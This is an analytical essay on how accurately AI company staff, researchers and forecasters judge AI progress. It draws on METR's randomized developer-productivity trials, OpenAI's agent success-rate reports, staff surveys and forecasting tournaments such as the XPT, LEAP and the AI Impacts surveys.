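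Selling shares to the public encourages caution instead. US law restricts how a company may promote itself around an offering. It also protects listed companies' forecasts if they carry suitable warnings, but this protection doesn't cover an initial public offering. A leader can tell a conference that AI will soon outdo almost everyone, but investors may sue if the company puts the same forecast in its prospectus and it proves wrong. This may be why Anthropic's filing was so guarded about how much AI had sped up its research. A company can therefore sound bolder or more cautious than its staff, depending on the occasion.

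Employees who speak anonymously, as in the Axios report on unreleased models, are free from some of these pressures. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous source works on the models or in marketing, and the reporter decides whom to call. Surveys like LEAP also keep individual answers anonymous, and their results include the unexciting answers along with the rest. This reduces the selection of which statements get published, but the people who take part may still be unrepresentative.

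Journalists then choose what to pass on. When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey results, which covered dozens of milestones, the headlines were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Journalists also simplify sceptical stories. Gizmodo presented LEAP as showing that superintelligence would take much longer than companies had promised, though LEAP's first three surveys did not include a question about when superintelligence would arrive.

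### Whether leaders simply know more

Leaders' forecasts could differ from other people's because leaders are better informed. A chief executive sees results from every team and knows how much computing power the company will have next year. An engineer may know one project well, and an economist on the LEAP panel usually knows only what is public.

One LEAP question shows how much accuracy forecasters can lose by ignoring leaders' public predictions. In 2025, panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Those who gave high estimates often cited Hassabis, who had said in January that DeepMind was close to solving one and would do so within a year or year and a half. Those who gave low estimates mostly didn't mention the claim, or dismissed it as corporate talk; one wrote of "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople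 with vested interests". The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI published its solution to Navier–Stokes, the problem DeepMind had been working on. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve it first, and his date was slightly early, but he was much closer than the median expert. This is a single case, and leaders' other predictions have a mixed record.

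If leaders are more confident because they have seen better models, staff who have used the same models should be more confident too. LEAP can't test this well because it has only 20 people from the leading companies, and its published comparisons combine their answers with those of the other 56 industry panellists. Anthropic's staff survey about Mythos Preview comes closest to a direct test, though it asked about one model's abilities and not about AGI. Only a few of the 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, or might soon be able to. Early access had not convinced most of them that AI was about to be better than almost all humans at almost all things, even though 2026 was the earlier of the two years their chief executive had named for this.

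## Whether people judge correctly how much AI helps their own work

Most insiders use AI models every day, so they can judge progress without relying on benchmarks or colleagues' stories. An engineer who now finishes a full day's work by lunch will naturally conclude that AI is advancing fast. This evidence seems hard to distort, because the engineer sees the failures as well as the successes.

People's estimates of how much time AI saves them rely on a guess, because they do each task only once, with or without AI, and have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Researchers can replace the guess with a measurement by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for, then comparing the average times for the two groups of tasks.

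### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged ten years old and more than 1.1 million lines of code.

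Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. It paid developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best at the time.

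The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use AI on 136 of them. Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result from a detailed description of the trial, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
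| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it took about 80. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown may have been slight, but even 2% more time is far from the 20% saving the developers perceived.

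The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged how using AI would change those times.

The experts' predictions were even less accurate than the developers'. If working on AI made people overrate it, the machine-learning experts, who included staff of leading AI companies, should have predicted a bigger time saving than the economists did. The two groups predicted almost the same saving, but the machine-learning group also included academics, who may have reduced any difference.

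### Why the developers were slower and didn't notice

The developers were free to ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had judged this perfectly, having the option would never have slowed them down, so their misjudgement partly caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten.

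Overconfidence in AI was one of the five factors. The developers also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects' size and complexity made AI perform worse. AI often lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line of code an old file format still needed. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before starting again by hand.

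One of the unsettled explanations may be part of why nobody noticed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a less tiring hour may well feel shorter. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle slightly more often.

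The developers had seen everything the AI produced for them, good and bad, and still got the direction of its effect wrong. This error is therefore different from the one that best-of-k examples cause, and a company couldn't fix it by stopping its staff from sharing highlights.

The slowdown was measured with tools that companies have since replaced several times, on work that suited those tools badly. Earlier experiments had found that AI made developers 21% or 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a very simple web server. Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant, in the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found it plausible that AI had slowed developers down on the selected tasks while they thought it sped them up, and objected mainly to broader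 interpretations. The participant felt faster with newer tools but conceded that the trial was a reason to be less sure of this.

Better tools can reverse the slowdown without making people better at judging how much AI helps them. But if people misjudge by the same proportion each time, their sense of progress can still be accurate. Suppose the same developers later believe that AI cuts their time from 100 minutes to 40, when the true figure is 60. They would think their time with AI had halved, from 80 minutes to 40, and they would be about right, since it fell from 119 to 60. One trial isn't enough to tell whether their overestimate stays in proportion like this.

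### The tasks that developers kept back

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI now cut the time a task took by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase.

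If these estimates are right, the returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup within about a year. But METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup has grown, because of who took part and what they worked on. (A review of the field, *Vibe Coding* (2026), wrongly describes the returning developers' estimate as essentially unchanged.)

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part in METR's study for that reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

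Keeping back even one such task can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks, the experiment would show no time saved.

Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

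METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, though it thought only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing ones, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. It also found that AI cut the time spent by about 12% on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much.

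Selection in this experiment made AI look less useful than it was, whereas hand-picked examples exaggerate its usefulness. This bias will grow as models improve, because the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse a trial that makes them give it up for half their tasks. An outsider who followed only such trials could miss much of the progress.

METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit AI enthusiasts.

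### Saving time and creating value

People can also be right about how much time AI saves and still overestimate what they gain from it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand. But the researcher would never have spent days on a dashboard, so the dashboard's value may be small.

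In a METR survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to Angels Den, a site for start-up investors. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR paid about 70% of the participants. The median gain in value was up from 1.3 times a year earlier, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates (Clawdbytes, 2026). METR's researchers suspected this was because their colleagues knew how much people tend to exaggerate in such surveys.

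METR (2026) analyzed work records from January 2026 for seven of its technical staff and estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit and puts the true gain in productivity much lower. Part of the reason is that AI speeds up only the work it is used for. If someone uses AI for half of an eight-hour day's work and does that half ten times as fast, the whole takes 4.4 hours, so they are 1.8 times as fast overall.

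Epoch AI applied a similar method to people who build AI tools. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change by 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work on 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much in a day unaided, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must have helped a great deal on those days. But Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

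### OpenAI's success rates

Companies can avoid guessing about time by counting how often AI succeeds at the work their staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did this for the company's own researchers. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

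Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, 2026) described the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, because OpenAI counted only successes without human help, and agents may have finished some of the remaining tasks after a researcher stepped in.

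The sample includes only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. Work they kept for themselves, perhaps because they expected an agent to fail, doesn't count against the agents.

An earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company judged success. An AI classifier searched the work for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the details may have changed.

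Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a measured success rate a great deal. Suppose an agent clearly succeeds at 32 tasks out of 100, clearly fails at 38, and leaves 30 in doubt. Ignoring the doubtful cases gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. If researchers' tasks become harder to verify over time, the published rate will cover a smaller share of them, mainly those that are easy to check.

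### How the choice of tasks changes the rate

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the models. This effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but only 25% of tasks that involved writing serving code. If the tasks were split evenly between the two, an agent would succeed at 52% of them (0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25%). If researchers shifted to 80% monitoring, the same model would succeed at 68% (0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25%), a rise of 16 points.

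With only these two kinds of work, overall success would be 25% if researchers handed over no monitoring, and 46% if monitoring made up 39% of tasks. A change in which tasks researchers hand over could therefore produce almost the whole rise that OpenAI reported, without any improvement in the agents. That would take an extreme shift, and agents at OpenAI do many other kinds of work. But their output did shift somewhat in that direction. It was mainly research and infrastructure code in January, and by August technical help and monitoring had grown notably.

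OpenAI could test whether a shift between kinds of work explains the doubling in success by publishing success rates for each kind in both months and averaging them using the March mix. If success still doubled, the shift could not be the reason. But researchers may also have learned which coding tasks suit an agent, and this comparison would miss that. A stricter test would run the March model on a sample of October's tasks. The strictest test would give agents a random sample of everything researchers needed to do, including the tasks they would have kept for themselves.

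Using a fixed set of tasks also removes the choice of what to delegate. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models scored 65% on average. If Epoch AI gives later models the same tasks, any rise in the score can't come from staff learning what to delegate, though the tasks may resemble the staff's real work less over time.

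People can also miss progress because they give a model harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 79% to 85% on monitoring tasks and from 25% to 40% on serving code, while monitoring falls from 80% to 30% of its tasks and serving code makes up the rest. Its overall success rate drops from 68% to 54%, although it has improved at both. A researcher who always assigns tasks at the limit of what models can do may see them fail about half the time year after year, and complain that nothing is changing.

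OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so both effects may be at work there. OpenAI compared tasks of similar length, which removes only some of the second effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The median researcher also went from using more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, partly because of a move to more expensive models. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from higher spending.

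Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work also uses OpenAI's rates. By one extrapolation, the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour benchmark tasks with 80% success, compared with about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI, a 133-fold difference. Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect in the benchmarks, whose designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. But researchers can also ask for things that nobody could deliver. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the 12-minute figure may understate what agents can do with feasible requests.

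### Surveys of AI company staff

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53, and analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. The figures for a year earlier were 28% and 20%. The estimated boost had more than doubled, but productivity itself had risen by only a quarter, from 1.2 to 1.5 times what it would have been without AI.

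Staff also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Some of it may have been valuable research that nobody had had time for, and some may have been less valuable work, such as building dashboards. Anthropic's percentages don't show how much of the work was of each kind.

Anthropic could compare these answers with the number of code changes its engineers completed each day, which had also risen. *Vibe Coding* objects that this measures the volume of output rather than productivity. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, but AI often writes more code than a task needs. In METR's 2025 trial, developers produced 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish. The increase in code could have been due to chance, but the result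 shows that more code doesn't have to mean faster work. Company leaders often predict the share of code that AI will write, but that share has the same weakness as a measure of productivity.

Some of the extra work AI creates falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual developers produced more, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and failures per change all grew several times faster than output. A developer can therefore be right that they write code faster without seeing that the team has gained much less.

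The answers also depend on who is asked. In one system card, Anthropic reported that heavy users of a new model gave estimates of the gain in their output with a median of two times and a mean of more than three. Heavy users are the people most likely to have found that AI suits their work, and the gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few of them gave very high estimates.

Other surveys asked whether a model could replace a researcher. The answers showed little of what insiders knew about productivity, because someone who answers no might think the model is useless or that it has tripled their output. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in the company's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing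 poor, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If six people with the agents would do as well as ten without them, the agents make each of the six about 1.7 times as productive. Respondents didn't have to estimate a percentage gain, but they still had to imagine working without AI, and the sacrifice was hypothetical.

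Even researchers who accurately judge their own productivity can misjudge how fast AI is advancing, because research also needs computing power. Suppose researchers spend half of a project working and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles the speed of their work, the project takes three-quarters as long, so research moves only a third faster. OpenAI acknowledged in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its counts of code and experiments.

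METR's study of Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring how fast the models themselves had improved. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it found. METR's estimate was close to Anthropic's private one, so the company seems to have judged its overall pace far better than the 16 developers judged their own speed. But Anthropic had internal measurements as well as its staff's impressions, and METR relied on much of the same data.

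## How forecasts by researchers and skilled forecasters turned out

An engineer's sense of working faster is hard to check, but anyone can score a forecast with a number and a date. Researchers and skilled forecasters have made many such forecasts about AI since 2016, and enough of the dates have passed that we can tell whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If working in AI makes people expect too much, AI researchers should have predicted more progress than occurred, and people outside the field should have been more accurate.

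### Four benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast the best scores models would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The entrants were professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

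The forecasters did worst on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best model scored 6.9% when they made their forecasts, and they expected 12.7% by June 2022. The result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Models also improved a little faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than forecast at classifying images altered to cause errors.

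The MATH forecast turned out far too low only because Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, when the best published score was about 7%, the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The contest's rules, quoted in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), required the score to be public but not the model. Minerva must have existed for some time before its paper came out, so its developers knew the forecast was far too low while the published scores still made it look too high.

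Putting more effort and money into forecasts didn't make them much more accurate. Eli Lifland, a well-regarded forecaster, published a MATH forecast that was further off than the crowd's. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities, and Steinhardt himself was surprised when the Hypermind forecasters predicted that models would score above 50% on it by 2025. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that researchers expected too little progress.

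A year later the experts' forecasts were more accurate. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of forecasts he had registered the previous July, both near the middle of what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, and Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

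Steinhardt offered two reasons for the change. In 2022 he had in mind experts' hallway remarks, while the 2023 opinions were numerical forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. Also, experts who bother to register forecasts may be more likely to be right. The first is a reason not to judge AI company staff by their passing remarks, since the same people may forecast more accurately when they have to write down a number.

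### Benchmarks and everything else

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions out of 111 that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Some concerned benchmarks, and the rest concerned other signs of progress: computing power, numbers of research papers, or economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

For each question, Prieto worked out the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the true value fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the crowd isn't biased, and bunch near the top if it expects too little. They were spread evenly over all 69 questions, but only because the crowd's underestimates of progress on benchmarks offset its overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of papers. The crowd also slightly overestimated the economic indicators,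 though that could have been chance.

When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

Some of these indicators had little to do with AI. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and another was the number of papers in six months, which depends on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT came out. The tournament is therefore good evidence that skilled forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that they overestimated AI's effects on the world.

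### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

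Four of them concerned what AI models could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
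| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four resulted from better language models, so it is safer to treat them as roughly one result, favouring the experts by about three to one.

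Some of that advantage may have come from following the news. Steinhardt found that in the first round the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, though Minerva had just reached 50%. The AI experts may have heard about Minerva before they submitted their forecasts. That would be a small version of the insider's advantage, although the Minerva paper was public.

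Across all 38 questions, specialists forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse.

Climate questions help explain why the experts' advantage disappeared. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

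One would expect this pattern if optimists about a technology are more likely to work on it. The AI experts may also have known more, but their accuracy on four AI questions doesn't prove it, because equally optimistic people with no special knowledge would also have done well in a field that moved this fast.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suited those rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

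### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

In late 2024, many people were arguing about whether AI progress had hit a wall. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an AI Digest survey that asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. The survey was open when OpenAI announced o3.

Of the 421 respondents, 73% had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of those who answered expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI helped to score their forecasts:

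| Question | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
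| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group was extremely optimistic, which led it to expect the large gains that occurred. Its benchmark forecasts were close, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. Other forecasters did overestimate progress. An early group of 15 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, and the result was well below even their lower quartile of 52%.

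The respondents' biggest benchmark error, on Cybench, came partly from guessing what companies would disclose. Some thought companies would prefer not to report a high score because it would suggest that a model was dangerous. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The rating went from "medium" to "high", which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Epoch AI thinks secrecy explains little of that second error, and that respondents mostly underestimated how much models could help people with basic training.

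Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Benchmark scores a year ahead are therefore a poor test of whose view of AGI is right. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them doubts that the benchmarks measure what matters. In the XPT, too, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

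### Whether models impress faster than they become useful

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines expect. If so, people who build models could correctly predict how the next one will perform on a test but still misjudge how much it will change anyone's work.

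Revenue is a rough test of usefulness, since customers can stop paying for a tool that doesn't help them. Even the optimistic respondents expected only about half of the actual revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting total of $4.7 billion because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting total. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest is because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of about 4.8.

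Revenue kept beating forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Lifland helped write, projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year by then, even though events overall had moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

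Measured by what customers pay, models became useful faster than nearly everyone expected. Revenue isn't the same as usefulness, though, because companies also pay to experiment or because they fear falling behind. Patel's claim holds up better for the economy as a whole. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. These two results are compatible because AI revenue can grow several-fold in a year and hardly show in national statistics. A hundred billion dollars in revenue is about a third of one per cent of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

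The share of work done with AI's help is a more direct measure, and by that measure use seems to be growing more slowly. Most forecasters on LEAP, the institute's regular panel, expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, apparently another underestimate. They may still have overestimated how fast use was growing. Murphy and colleagues explain that panellists saw a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, which researchers later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, AI-assisted work grew by about 40%, while the forecasters had expected it to double.

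### LEAP's forecasts by late 2026

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, and its panellists knew about reasoning models such as o3 when they made them. Several of their benchmark forecasts were nonetheless out of date within months:

| Question | Experts' median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
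| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

On FrontierMath, only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, but models passed 90% four years before the deadline. The experts were still closer than the public, whose median forecast was 50%. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of the others, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

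Todd attributes part of this error to thinking in percentage points. At the low end of a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. One way to apply this idea to a whole benchmark is to use odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. On FrontierMath, the odds rose from about 0.02 in November 2024 to 0.69 at the end of 2025, a factor of 34 in 13 months. Nine more months at the same rate would have brought them to 7.8, a score of about 89%. Extending the trend in percentage points gives only 67%. The actual score was 94%. The right scale is easy to choose with hindsight, but the example shows how a forecaster who follows the trend closely can still predict far too low a score.

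LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. In a survey conducted in November and December 2025, the median expert expected models to score 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

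A reader of the institute's post noticed that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved at least one, though not the same one, and together they had solved three. The new model therefore added two problems to the total that models had solved, a smaller advance than its score suggests. With 15 problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the test is too small to be a reliable measure of the speed of progress.

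The time horizon forecast came closest, and it also shows how early access affects what people find surprising. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened that survey on 20 April 2026, the longest published horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, so nearly all the progress the experts expected in eight months appeared in under three weeks. But Anthropic had already announced the model when the survey opened, and its staff had been using it for about eight weeks.

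In October, Todd thought six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. Naam extrapolated a much higher figure, 26.7 hours for September. If either is right, the panel's forecast is far too low.

Superforecasters seem to have raised their expectations of AI. In 2022 they expected less from it than experts did on all four of the XPT's capability questions. By the spring of 2026, their median date for AI reaching an eight-hour time horizon was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

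### Twenty-eight years early

AI Impacts has repeated its survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the first two surveys. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry as well as the best humans. Six milestones came sooner than the median predicted date, and six came later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

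The 2022 survey used the same milestones, and its forecasts looked very inaccurate. Nine milestones came early and none came late. Three of the nine had happened before the survey, including a poker program's victory over champions in 2019, which researchers expected in 2027. ChatGPT achieved five of the others about three months after the survey ended, when researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

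The score of nine to nil is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late when Alexander graded it in 2023. With any forecast of when something will happen, the error is visible immediately if the event comes early, but not until the forecast date has passed if it comes late. For the first few years, the known errors will therefore mostly be forecasts that were too cautious, even if the forecasters had no bias. The comparison of LEAP's 2030 forecasts with results from 2026 has the same weakness, but questions about a fixed date that has passed, such as those in the survey for 2025, avoid this problem.

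The size of the errors is better evidence. Researchers with a good sense of the field would not often be wrong by nine years about something three months away. The researchers who made these forecasts were also poor at judging the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between the order they predicted and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suggests that researchers choose an interval that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date, such as a few years for a problem that seems hard but manageable, or 30 years for one that seems very hard but possible. People who think this way give much the same interval whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if researchers had kept to their intervals, and not at all if they had kept to their dates.

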